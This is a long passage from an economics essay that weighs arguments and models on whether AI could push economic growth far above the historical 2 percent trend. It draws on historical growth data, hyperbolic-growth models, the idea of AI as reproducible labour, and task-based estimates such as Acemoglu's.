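The second step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because the trend doesn't show how fast incomes would have grown without electricity or computers. If growth would otherwise have faded, these technologies did raise it, and growth stayed at 2 percent because many large contributions happened to arrive in time. AI could then be as important as electricity and still leave growth at 2 percent, or it could add to the other contributions and push growth above 2 percent. Growth models can't settle this because, as Jones points out, economists designed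 the main ones to reproduce the steady growth of the past century and a half. A forecast of 2 percent for the next century from such a model mostly restates that past growth.

### Statistical forecasts for the next century

The rule becomes more useful when it comes with a range of error. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, estimated one from the incomes of 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. They smoothed out movements shorter than about fifteen years and then split each country's income into two parts:

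log of income per person = common path + the country's own position

The common path follows the average of the OECD countries. A country's position is its distance above or below that path. In the model, every position drifts back toward a typical level, but so slowly that most rich countries take more than 300 years to close half the gap.

The model's median forecast is that the common path will rise by 1.9 percent a year over the next hundred years, with a two-thirds chance that the rate will be between 0.9 and 2.7 percent. For the United States over the next fifty years, the two-thirds range is 0.6 to 2.7 percent.

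Pooling the countries corrects a serious fault in simple extrapolation. When Müller and colleagues forecast each country from its own past alone, they projected that South Korea would be more than six times as rich as the United States in a hundred years. In the joint model, fast growers slow down. China's growth falls to the common rate, and Singapore, already one of the richest countries, averages 1.4 percent. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that a boom will continue indefinitely. But Asia's fast growers were mostly adopting technology that richer countries already had, and they slowed as they ran out of things to copy. That reason would not apply to a boom that began in the leading economy with new technology.

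Müller and colleagues also tested the model by fitting it to data ending in 1977, 1987 or 1997 and comparing its forecasts with what happened over the following decades. The 1977 forecasts were too optimistic, and about half the countries ended up in the bottom quarter of their predicted ranges. The later forecasts did reasonably well. Growth on the common path was below the median forecast in all six tests, though well within the predicted range each time. The test periods overlap, so this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, but the tests show no sign that the model's growth forecasts were too low.

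The width of the range depends on an assumption about how much the underlying growth rate of the rich countries can drift over time. The 118 years of data contain almost no information about this drift, so Müller and colleagues had to supply a plausible value, and fitting the model barely changed it. If they assume 50 percent more drift, the two-thirds range widens from 0.9–2.7 percent to 0.5–2.9 percent. None of these ranges comes near 20 percent, because growth has varied so little since 1900 and they are calculated as if it will vary in the same way over the next century.

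### Errors when growth changed pace

American growth has changed pace several times since the Second World War. With Jones's figures for each period, we can compare two versions of the rule, one that extends the average growth rate since 1870 and one that extends the rate from the most recent period.

| Year of forecast | Average since 1870 | Preceding period | Following period |
|---|---|---|---|
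| 1973 | 2.06% | 2.50% (1950–73) | 1.82% (1973–95) |
| 1995 | 2.02% | 1.82% (1973–95) | 2.55% (1995–2001) |
| 2001 | 2.04% | 2.55% (1995–2001) | 1.72% (2001–07) |

Forecasts based on the long average miss by a mean of 0.36 percentage points, and those based on the recent rate miss by 0.75. Both would have done better in other years, because economists chose these dates with hindsight as the moments when growth changed. Still, the comparison suggests that a forecaster should give little weight to the last decade or so, whether it was good or bad. For example, in 1938, after a decade in which American income per person had not grown, the economist Alvin Hansen warned of lasting stagnation, but from 1950 to 1973 income per person grew by 2.5 percent a year.

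Growth in output per hour fell from 3.3 percent a year in 1948–73 to 1.6 percent in 1973–95. All of the slowdown was in TFP, the part of growth that measured inputs don't explain. Jones writes that the slowdown's causes are "much debated but not convincingly pinned down". Growth recovered to 3.0 percent in the late 1990s, as computers spread, but was back down to 1.7 percent in 2007–13, so the computer boom is a fair example of a technology that raised growth only briefly. Extrapolating from past growth would not have predicted any of these changes, and economists have struggled to explain them even afterwards.

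Growth has also varied around the steady 2 percent from one generation to the next. By Müller and colleagues' figures, American growth averaged 1.4 percent a year in 1901–30, 2.2 percent in 1931–60, 2.5 percent in 1961–90 and 1.5 percent in 1991–2017. Incomes double in 28 years at the highest of these rates and in 50 years at the lowest. An economist who forecasts 2 percent should expect to be wrong by half a point over a generation. An error of 18 points would require growth of 20 percent a year, which has not happened over any generation since 1870.

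### The same rule before the Industrial Revolution

Something of the kind did happen earlier. DeLong, in *The Reality of Economic Growth*, gives rough estimates of world population and income going back thousands of years. Suppose that a forecaster in 1800 had known the figures for 1500 and 1800 and extended the trend to 1900:

| | 1500 | 1800 | 1900, on trend | 1900, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
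| Population (millions) | 425 | 900 | 1,156 | 1,625 |
| Income per person | $175 | $250 | $282 | $850 |
| World output (billions) | $74 | $225 | $325 | $1,381 |

Actual output was more than four times the forecast. A forecaster in 1750 would probably have done worse, since growth had already begun to pick up by 1800.

Jones has separate figures for Western Europe and the United States, where industry spread first. Income per person there grew by 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1820 and by 1.24 percent from 1820 to 1900, eight times as fast. By Clancy's measure of explosive growth, the West made nearly 700 years of progress at the old pace in 80 years. If the old trend had continued to 2006, average income would have been about $1,600 that year instead of $26,200.

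A forecaster in 1820 had more than three centuries of steady growth to go on, twice as long as the record behind the 2 percent rule. Some of that steadiness may be an illusion, because historians reconstruct early incomes from thin evidence and miss ups and downs that nobody recorded. But the later rise in growth is far too large to be a measurement error. The growth rate has risen several-fold at least once, with no sign of the change in the long, stable record before it.

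### Choosing which past to extrapolate

The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the third step of the argument, that AI is a technology like electricity. A forecaster's reference class is the set of past cases they extrapolate from. If AI belongs with electricity, cars and computers, the right reference class is the past 150 years, and growth will stay near 2 percent. But AI may belong with farming and industry, in which case the right class is the past 10,000 years or more, during which growth has accelerated enormously. Growth economists accept both sets of facts. Jones and Romer's *The New Kaldor Economic Growth Facts* lists thousands of years of accelerating growth among the facts that a theory of growth should explain.

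*Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the past two million years into three periods, hunting, farming and industry, each with its own roughly constant growth rate. Hunters' output doubled about every 225,000 years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson writes that world output now doubles about every fifteen years, some sixty times faster than it did under farming, which implies that farming output doubled about every 900 years. The change to farming was sharp because farming mostly replaced hunting, while industry grew up alongside farming and took over more gradually.

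Hanson assumes that the next change will resemble these two. World output doubled about eight times in each period, growing by a factor of a few hundred. At fifteen years each, eight doublings take 120 years, so the industrial period should end fairly soon. If growth in the next period is again about a hundred times faster, the economy will double in days or weeks. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gives a more cautious forecast, that within the next fifty years or so a new period might begin in which output doubles every one month to four years. Even doubling every four years means growth of 19 percent a year, close to the threshold for explosive growth. Hanson says that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change, and two earlier changes are too few to support a much stronger claim.

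*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) treats the same history as one continuous acceleration. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, begins with a forecast he considers reasonable under current conditions: growth of 2.5 percent a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poor countries are catching up. He then tests that forecast against the longer record by fitting a model to world output since 10,000 BCE. In the model, a larger economy can grow faster, and random shocks such as plagues and booms affect everything that comes after them. Roodman (2026) finds that an explosion, in which the model's output becomes infinite, is "all but inevitable", with a median date of 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* (Davidson) notes that the model gives a 50 percent chance that annual growth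 reaches 30 percent by 2043.

Roodman's model fits the historical figures a little too closely. Most of them fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions, but only about a fifth would if the random shocks in the model were the right size. The reason may be that old estimates of world output are smoother than the history they describe. In a forum discussion of the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who is evidently Roodman admits that "the data are so bad" that the mathematics may add little to an ordinary verbal debate. He also doesn't treat 2047 as a prediction to plan around. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of growth suggest, and that accelerating growth is easier to explain in theory than constant growth.

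A forecast based on the long history of growth depends on how we measure time. Growth has jumped to a faster rate twice in about 12,000 years, or once every 6,000 years, so if we count years, the chance of a jump in the next 25 is about 0.4 percent. If we instead count doublings of output, as Hanson's argument does, there has been a jump about every eight doublings. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, so the chance of a jump in that time is about 12 percent, which is thirty times the first estimate even though both are based on the same two events. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether forecasters should rely on the long acceleration or the recent lack of it, and the growth figures alone don't settle the question.

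### How the accelerating trend has done

Extrapolating the acceleration has a record too, and its most famous forecast came due in November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off. The three researchers supposed that people, who can communicate, cooperate better as they become more numerous, and that a larger population therefore grows at a faster rate. A slightly simplified version of their equation is

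increase in N per year = N² / C

where N is the population and C is a constant. Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate, N/C, so twice as many people multiply twice as fast. The solution is

N = C / (T − t)

where t is the date and T is the date on which the population becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. In ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, but here each doubling takes half of the time left until T.

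The best fit put T at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. But the curve matched the historical estimates to within about 7 percent. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the curve's population figures stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Umpleby's list of articles about the forecast includes a 1987 one titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

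The formula then failed. For 2023 it gives around 50 billion people, when there were about 8 billion. Shortly before the date when the formula predicts an infinite population, TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the population at about 8.3 billion.

The first signs that the forecast was failing came decades before its population totals proved wrong. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just after the forecast appeared. The curve implies average growth of 2.6 percent a year between 1975 and 2000. By DeLong's figures, actual growth in those years was 1.6 percent, down from 1.9 percent in the previous quarter-century. The total stayed near the curve partly because faster growth than the formula implied had put the population above the curve by 1975, and it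 took years to fall back. Anyone testing a forecast of accelerating growth should therefore check the growth rate before the level.

The margin of five and a half years measures only how far the old estimates scatter around the curve. It doesn't account for people deciding to have fewer children, which is what happened. Von Foerster and colleagues knew this could happen. They wrote that the population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had, and they wanted governments to hold it steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to Shendruk, the birth rate has since fallen by roughly half. The range that Müller and colleagues give for the next century has the same limitation as von Foerster's margin, although they forecast steady growth.

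The claim that one curve describes two thousand years of population growth was also wrong. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. A hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in 2030 fits well only between about 1700 and 2000. Before that, population followed a much slower curve, which would have reached infinity in 3130. On this evidence, the Industrial Revolution was a distinct break, as in Hanson's account, and Roodman's smooth acceleration is harder to defend. Yakovenko also forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. TechSpot's report already gave a higher population, although the two figures may come from different statistical series.

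World output has followed a similar course. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling took: 200 years for the one that ended in 1765, then 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer. Hanson expected the industrial doubling time to fall from fifteen years toward about six, but so far it has lengthened. His forecast of a new period of growth allowed fifty years, until 2048, so it could still come true.

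Forecasts based only on the long-run trend have predicted faster growth for half a century and been wrong throughout. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* thinks this is what normally happens to models of early growth, which fit the past well until the growth pattern changes. Supporters of explosive growth reply that they know why the acceleration stopped. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute it to slower population growth, and they expect AI workers to take the place of the missing people. That may be right, but it is an argument about causes, and the long-run trend gives it little support.

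### What a long steady record can reveal

We should expect to have seen 150 years of 2 percent growth whether explosive growth has to wait for machines that can do nearly all the work people do or is never going to happen. The record therefore has a strength of 1 in the rule for updating odds and leaves the odds unchanged. An economist who doubts explosive growth needs some other reason to think that AI will not be able to do that work, or that growth would stay slow even if it could.

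The record does count heavily against the looser argument that growth will explode simply because AI is an extraordinarily important technology. Electricity and computers were also extraordinarily important, yet growth was no faster in 1991–2017 than in the first thirty years of the twentieth century, give or take a tenth of a percentage point. Anyone who expects AI that only helps people with part of their work to cause a large and lasting acceleration has to explain why earlier tools of that kind didn't.

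A stable trend also helps us recognise a change once it has begun, and we can recognise larger changes sooner. Müller and colleagues estimate that random shocks to growth in the rich countries have a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points a year. Over ten years many of these shocks cancel out, which leaves an error of 3.3/√10, or about 1 point, in the average. If AI raised growth from 2 to 3.5 percent, we could easily mistake the increase for good luck even after a decade. Growth of 20 percent would be unmistakable within a year or two, but a forecast wouldn't be much use by then.

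## Treating labour as an input that investment cannot multiply

For the past century and a half, investors could build more machines but not more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to remove that limit by making labour a reproducible input, which an economy can multiply by spending output on it. Machines are already reproducible, but labour has been closer to land, because adults take about twenty years to raise and families in rich countries have few children. Potlogea and Ho (2025) write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the main lesson of the research on explosive growth is that AI labour is far easier to accumulate than human labour. If they are right, an economist who extends the 2 percent trend is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that labour will stay scarce.

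The scarce input has changed before. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) explains that before industrialisation, land was scarce and labour was reproducible, because any extra food soon led to a larger population. Labour became the scarce input once technology advanced quickly and people could build more factories. Wages rose as a result, and living standards in the advanced economies have grown about twentyfold.

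### Why investment alone runs out

The production function shows why a fixed workforce limits growth. Dividing both sides by capital gives output per unit of capital:

Y/K = A (L/K)^(1−a)

If capital grows while labour and technology stay the same, L/K falls, and each new machine adds less than the one before. Meanwhile, the capital stock grows according to

growth of K = s × Y/K − d

where s is the saving rate, the share of output that people save and invest, and d is depreciation, the share of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

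Suppose yearly output is 40 percent of the capital stock, people save 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Capital at first grows by 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. But with a at 0.375, output per unit of capital falls as machines accumulate. When it reaches 0.25, all saving goes to replacing worn-out machines and growth stops. By then the capital stock has slightly more than doubled, but output has risen by only a third. If people save 40 percent instead, growth lasts longer, but output still levels off at about twice its starting level. Economists have taught this result since the 1950s, and it is a good reason to distrust any forecast that an investment boom will last indefinitely.

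### When investment can buy workers

Now suppose a computer running AI software can do everything a worker does. Firms can then buy computers as well as ordinary machines, so L grows along with K. Doubling both doubles output. If we count the computers as capital, output per unit of capital stops falling, and the economy can keep growing at its initial rate.

Besiroglu illustrated this at Stanford with a data-centre chip. As *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* reports, a chip costing about $50,000 does roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain. With software as efficient as the brain, it could produce as much in a year as a worker does. If that output is worth $50,000, it would cover the chip's price, and Besiroglu concluded that productive capacity could double every year.

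Output per unit of capital is 1 in this example, so growth is simply the saving rate minus depreciation. Doubling every year requires people to reinvest everything the machines produce, and the machines must never wear out. More ordinary assumptions give much lower growth, as the following figures show for machines that depreciate by 20 percent a year:

| Share of output saved | Growth if a machine earns its price in one year | Growth if it takes two years |
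|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | −7.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 5% |
| 75% | 55% | 17.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 30% |

Explosive growth is therefore possible in Besiroglu's example, but only if people save about half of what they produce.

A chip also needs electricity, buildings and other equipment before it can do anything useful. Erdil and Besiroglu's model includes ordinary capital alongside AI workers, with no technological progress at all, and growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

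cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimate the cost per worker at $15,000, which requires a saving rate of about 20 percent, close to what Western countries have saved in the past. But their inputs seem to imply a cost of $37,500 and a saving rate of 38 percent, because they assume that a $30,000 chip uses $30,000 of electricity over three years and does the work of about 1.6 brains. Besiroglu's figure of $50,000 would require a rate of 46 percent. These rates also leave out depreciation, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that the required saving roughly doubles if capital loses 30 percent of its value each year.

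Cheaper hardware could make up for all of this. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend of computation prices halving every two and a half years. At that rate, the $37,500 cost would fall to about $2,300 in ten years, and a saving rate of 11 percent would be enough even with heavy depreciation. Robot prices may not fall as fast, and an industrial robot costs around $100,000. The estimate of the brain's computing power is also very uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth unlikely at current prices if the brain does ten times as many calculations as they assume.

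The most important premise is that AI does the whole of a worker's job, because any task still done by humans keeps labour partly scarce. A less obvious premise is that AI's work keeps its value as more AI workers are added. A worker's output is worth $50,000 while workers are scarce. If firms add a billion AI workers but can't add the land, energy or customers to go with them, the next AI worker's output will be worth much less, and growth will slow as it does with a fixed workforce.

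### Adding ideas

These calculations have held technology fixed, and letting it improve strengthens the case for explosive growth. A second factory needs its own building and machines but can use the same design as the first, so doubling every physical input should double output even with no new ideas. If some of the additional workers are researchers, they will also produce new ideas, which every factory can use at the same time. Output then more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

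Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises TFP by about 0.32 percent. Doubling all inputs doubles output directly and eventually raises TFP by a factor of 2^0.32, or 1.25, so output ends up 2.5 times as large. The economy can then invest more than twice as much as before, and growth speeds up. This can happen even if some inputs stay fixed, provided that doubling the reproducible inputs, with technology unchanged, raises output by more than a factor of 2^0.68, or by about 60 percent. Today's economy falls well short, because doubling capital alone raises output by only about 30 percent. If AI labour can be doubled as well, only a large contribution from fixed inputs would prevent acceleration, provided research remains as productive as the estimate implies.

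The same reasoning, which the economist Michael Kremer set out in 1993, explains why growth accelerated for thousands of years. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. If people also have more children whenever there is more food, population grows as fast as technology allows. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, as in von Foerster's equation. Kremer also found some evidence that doesn't depend on guesses about ancient output. Rising seas separated several regions at the end of the last ice age, and by 1500 the regions that had started with more land and people had better technology. This fits the argument, though there were only a few such regions.

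On this account, the acceleration ended when families became smaller, because additional output no longer produced additional inventors. In Clancy and Besiroglu's debate, Besiroglu added that electricity and computers didn't restart the acceleration because neither could fully substitute for people. Clancy agreed that AI could restart it in principle, but pointed out that economists don't usually attribute past accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence. Many give more weight to institutions such as secure property rights. If institutions were the main cause, a larger workforce of machines might raise output without setting off the same acceleration.

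### Economists' own models

Academic economists have studied reproducible labour in detail. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into very small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine needs to do each one. As computing power grows, machines take over harder tasks. If there is a limit to how hard human tasks can be, machines eventually take over all of them, which Korinek and Suh call artificial general intelligence (AGI).

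| Scenario | Pace of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Output grows about 2% a year and wages keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year; wages rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Growth takes off sooner; wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, the rest very slowly | Wages collapse, then recover from about the ninth year |

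The 18 percent comes from the same formula as Besiroglu's example. After full automation, a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year and depreciates by 10 percent. Households in the model respond to the high return on investment by saving 56 percent of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18 percent. No large country saves that much today, not even China. If households saved 25 percent, the fully automated economy would grow by only 2.5 percent a year.

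*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys a wide range of such models and emphasises the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily machines can replace workers. It is now 1 or lower, so a shortage of workers limits output however many machines there are. If AI raises it above 1 across the economy, capital can drive growth by itself. In the simplest case, growth is rapid unless each machine can build very few copies of itself in a year or people save almost nothing. If the machines also improve, growth keeps accelerating. Trammell and Korinek are less sure about the effect of automating only research, which could cause explosive growth or just a modest speed-up.

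They also point out that, as of 2025, the economic data didn't show the expected early signs of explosive growth: labour and capital were still poor substitutes, growth wasn't rising, and computers weren't rapidly becoming a larger share of capital. These signs might appear only shortly before an explosion, so their absence is better evidence about the recent past than about the 2030s.

Economists already study the mechanism. The *Annual Review of Economics* published Trammell and Korinek's survey in 2026, and newer papers extend it. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), output becomes infinite in finite time when firms accumulate capital and use data to automate more tasks. Machines and workers need not be close substitutes at the start, because the growing stock of data lets machines take over more of the work.

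This criticism is fairer of applied forecasts. Most of the low estimates in Cunningham's collection add up what AI will save on existing tasks and leave out the possibility of enlarging the workforce by building AI workers. Economists in Karger's survey often mentioned the ageing human workforce, but growth in the number of AI workers was not among their most common themes, even when they considered rapid AI progress. This is a serious omission in forecasts for the late 2040s.

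This treatment of labour matters less over a few years. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, know the theory well, but their model for 2026–30 has no saving decisions, no distinction between computers and other capital, and no rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Growth still reaches 15 percent a year in their extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, though they don't estimate how likely that scenario is.

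Models that do include reproducible AI labour also have problems. Epoch's model, which Potlogea and Ho discuss, put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion planned for the largest announced project. They admit that they can't fully explain the gap. The model's default settings also produce growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. They still take the model as a reason to consider explosive growth more plausible, because such growth appeared even after they added several obstacles to it. But such a large error about investment makes the model a poor guide to when explosive growth would begin.

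### Inputs that could stay scarce

Land and minerals would remain fixed even if labour became reproducible. Trammell and Korinek show that this need not matter much at first. In a model where natural resources keep a constant share of income, long-run growth is

growth of output = growth of TFP / share of income going to fixed inputs

Natural resources now account for less than 5 percent of income. If labour were automated and natural resources were the only fixed input, TFP growth of 1 percent a year would produce output growth of 20 percent. When labour is also fixed, fixed inputs account for about two thirds of income, and the same TFP growth produces output growth of 1.5 percent.

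The formula holds only if the resource share stays constant. If nothing can easily replace a resource, its share of income rises as everything else becomes plentiful, and eventually it limits the growth of the whole economy. Korinek and Suh find that growth ends in stagnation when they add a fixed supply of minerals to their model. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that firms find it hard to replace energy with other inputs in the short run but much easier in the long run. But explosive growth would leave little time for that adjustment.

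The physical limits are distant. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that built-up land could expand nearly a hundredfold, and they consider a hundredfold larger economy possible even without using resources more efficiently. That would allow about 17 years of growth at 30 percent a year, though few people would want to live on a planet covered in buildings and solar panels. Rare-earth metals, which electronics makers need, are common in the Earth's crust but at low concentrations, so extracting more mainly takes energy and money.

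In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu proposed a test for any claim that a shortage of some resource will stop growth. The resource must be vital, advanced technology must offer no substitute, and even a huge effort must fail to raise its supply about tenfold. Few resources would meet all three conditions. Clancy replied that many small shortages in different industries could stop growth together, even if no single one did.

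Firms can build more chip factories and power plants, so the difficulty is how quickly they can do it. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, whose economy sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15, and argue that AI could help builders go twice as fast. The computing power of installed Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months, according to figures Trammell and Korinek cite. Yet computers and similar equipment account for less than 2 percent of American GDP. Chipmakers can grow that fast while they draw workers, power and materials from the rest of the economy, which the economy as a whole can't do.

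Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated the chance that an unforeseen input will become the new bottleneck. Growth has risen about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one major bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared in that time. From this they derive a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth rises tenfold, though a base rate from a single event is weak evidence either way. They think the true figure is lower, since labour and capital together seem to contribute far more than the 60 percent condition requires.

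Saving may be a harder problem than land. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live on income from capital tend to save more than wage earners, so automation could raise saving by shifting income to owners. It could also lower saving if retired people own most of the capital. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, add that workers' savings help to pay for automation, so replacing workers too quickly could reduce that funding. This risk ends once the owners of machines save enough from their own income to pay for further automation.

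### Hammond's objection to constant returns

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond disputes the mathematics behind explosive growth models. If reproducible inputs have an exponent of exactly 1, output rises in proportion to them and growth can continue forever. If the exponent is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually stop growth. Hammond calls the requirement of exactly 1 a knife-edge condition and considers models that depend on it thought experiments.

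Besiroglu's chip example, with half of output saved and 20 percent annual depreciation, shows how much the exact exponent matters. If the exponent is 0.95, capital grows 30 percent a year at first and still grows about 20 percent a year after it has multiplied a hundredfold. If the exponent is 0.8, capital stops growing at around a hundred times its initial level. At today's 0.375, it stops when it has slightly more than quadrupled. An exponent below 1 therefore rules out growth that lasts forever, but one close to 1 still allows explosive growth for a decade or two.

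Hammond has other reasons to expect a lower exponent. Increasing returns in one firm or city may not extend to the whole economy. For example, a pizzeria that keeps getting better at making pizza will run out of people who want more pizza. He also argues that countries differ in income mainly because of technology and institutions, since migrants from poor countries earn far more as soon as they reach the United States. This is a good reason to doubt that machines alone would make a badly run country rich, but it applies less to AI workers in the United States, who would have American technology and institutions from the start.

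Hammond also asks who would buy all the output, since factories that only build more factories end in wasted investment. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that most countries could multiply their GDP many times over, with no new technology, by raising everyone to the living standard of their richest residents. People would probably find uses for that much income, but it has to reach them, and wages collapse in most of Korinek and Suh's scenarios.

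### Scarcities that people overcame

Economists have treated inputs as fixed before and been wrong. In 1798 Thomas Malthus imagined Britain's population, which he put at seven million, doubling every 25 years while food production rose by the same amount each time. After a century there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million. Malthus expected hunger and late marriage to keep the population from growing that large, and his account was roughly right for most of earlier history. By 1901 Britain had 37 million people, who lived much better than their great-grandparents had. Farmers were growing more on each acre, steamships and railways were bringing grain from the American prairies, and families had started to have fewer children.

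William Stanley Jevons made a similar argument about coal in 1865. British consumption was growing by about 3.5 percent a year, and at that rate it would reach 2.6 billion tons a year by 1961, far more than the mines could supply. Jevons concluded that Britain's industrial growth could not last, and he thought oil too scarce to replace coal. He was right that coal production couldn't keep growing at that pace, since it peaked at under 300 million tons in 1913. But the British economy has grown more than tenfold since he wrote, and Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024.

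Both men mistook a limit on one resource for a limit on the economy, and economists may be making the same mistake with labour. Their cases should also make us wary of confident claims that land or minerals will stop an AI boom. However, British industry and transport took many decades to move from coal to oil and gas, so these cases give little reason to expect that the next scarce input can be replaced within a few years.

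### Investment booms that slowed

Forecasters have also expected too much from investment. The Soviet Union grew quickly after the Second World War by putting a large share of its output into factories and moving peasants into them. The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's economics textbook, then the most widely used in America, suggested that Soviet output might overtake American output between 1984 and 1997. The 1980 edition moved the dates to 2002 and 2012. According to estimates in Gur Ofer's 1987 survey, Soviet growth fell from nearly 6 percent a year in the 1950s to about 2 percent in the early 1980s, although the capital stock was still growing by about 6 percent. Output per unit of capital was therefore falling by around 4 percent a year.

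The formula predicts this when planners can keep adding machines but not workers. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer argued in 1995 that Soviet industry was unusually bad at substituting machines for people, which made the diminishing returns worse. Erdil and Besiroglu can accept this, since their forecast depends on AI removing the shortage of workers. But Soviet planners also built a lot that nobody wanted, and a rush to build AI workers could waste capital too.

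East Asia's boom led to a longer dispute. The economist Alwyn Young calculated that TFP in Singapore grew by only about 0.2 percent a year between 1966 and 1990, while output grew by more than 8 percent. Paul Krugman made the finding famous in a 1994 essay, *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, which compared Singapore's growth to the Soviet Union's. Singapore's investment had risen from 11 percent of output to more than 40, and the share of its population in work had risen from 27 percent to 51. Krugman expected growth to slow because a country can't repeat such increases. Growth did slow, but by then Singapore was one of the richest countries in the world.

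Chang-Tai Hsieh challenged Young's calculation in 2002. If Singapore had grown only by adding machines, the return on each machine should have fallen, but Hsieh found that it had stayed roughly constant. He estimated that TFP had grown more than 2 percentage points a year faster than Young had calculated. If Hsieh is right, even the best-known example of growth through investment depended on improving technology. Whichever of them is right, Singapore could not repeat its near-doubling of the share of its people in work. A boom in AI workers would escape that limit only if it didn't need more people to work alongside them.

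## Adding up the savings on tasks AI can do today

Most economists who forecast small effects from AI start with the work people already do. They estimate how much of it AI can take over or speed up and how much money that would save, then express the saving as a share of the economy. Haskel and Corrado, two economists who study productivity, call this method task accounting. Published estimates, most of them made this way, range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year, so the results depend heavily on the inputs.

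### Hulten's theorem

The method rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. For a small improvement,

gain in TFP ≈ affected share of the economy × cost saving there

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of all spending and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.2 percent less labour and capital, so TFP rises by about 0.2 percent. Firms will also buy more bookkeeping at the lower price, but this adds little. They were already buying it up to the point where another hour was barely worth its cost, so the extra hours are worth at most about 10 percent more than firms now pay. If firms buy 10 percent more bookkeeping, the additional gain is only around 0.01 percent.

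Forecasters like the theorem because they can use it without knowing how firms would rearrange their work. But it holds only if prices reflect costs throughout the economy and the improvement is small. If bookkeeping became 90 percent cheaper, its current share of spending would be a poor guide to the gain, and work that had not improved would limit that gain.

### Acemoglu's estimate and a tenfold larger one

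Acemoglu (2024) applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He needed four numbers:

1. Tasks exposed to AI make up 20 percent of the economy, measured by the wages firms pay for them.
2. Within ten years, firms can profitably use AI for 23 percent of those tasks, or 4.6 percent of the economy.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of those tasks by 27 percent.
4. Labour is 53.5 percent of the total cost in the industries concerned, so the total cost falls by 14.4 percent.

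Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or just under 0.07 percentage points a year. Cunningham quotes 0.71 percent, the figure in an early draft. That figure is higher because the draft used a labour share of 57 percent, which makes the total cost fall by 15.4 percent. Acemoglu then assumes firms add capital in proportion to the TFP gain, which makes GDP 1.16 percent larger after ten years.

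In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the same formula. The last column below shows a deliberately generous case.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Generous case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Part of it where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 50% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 55% |
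| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 11% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 1 point |

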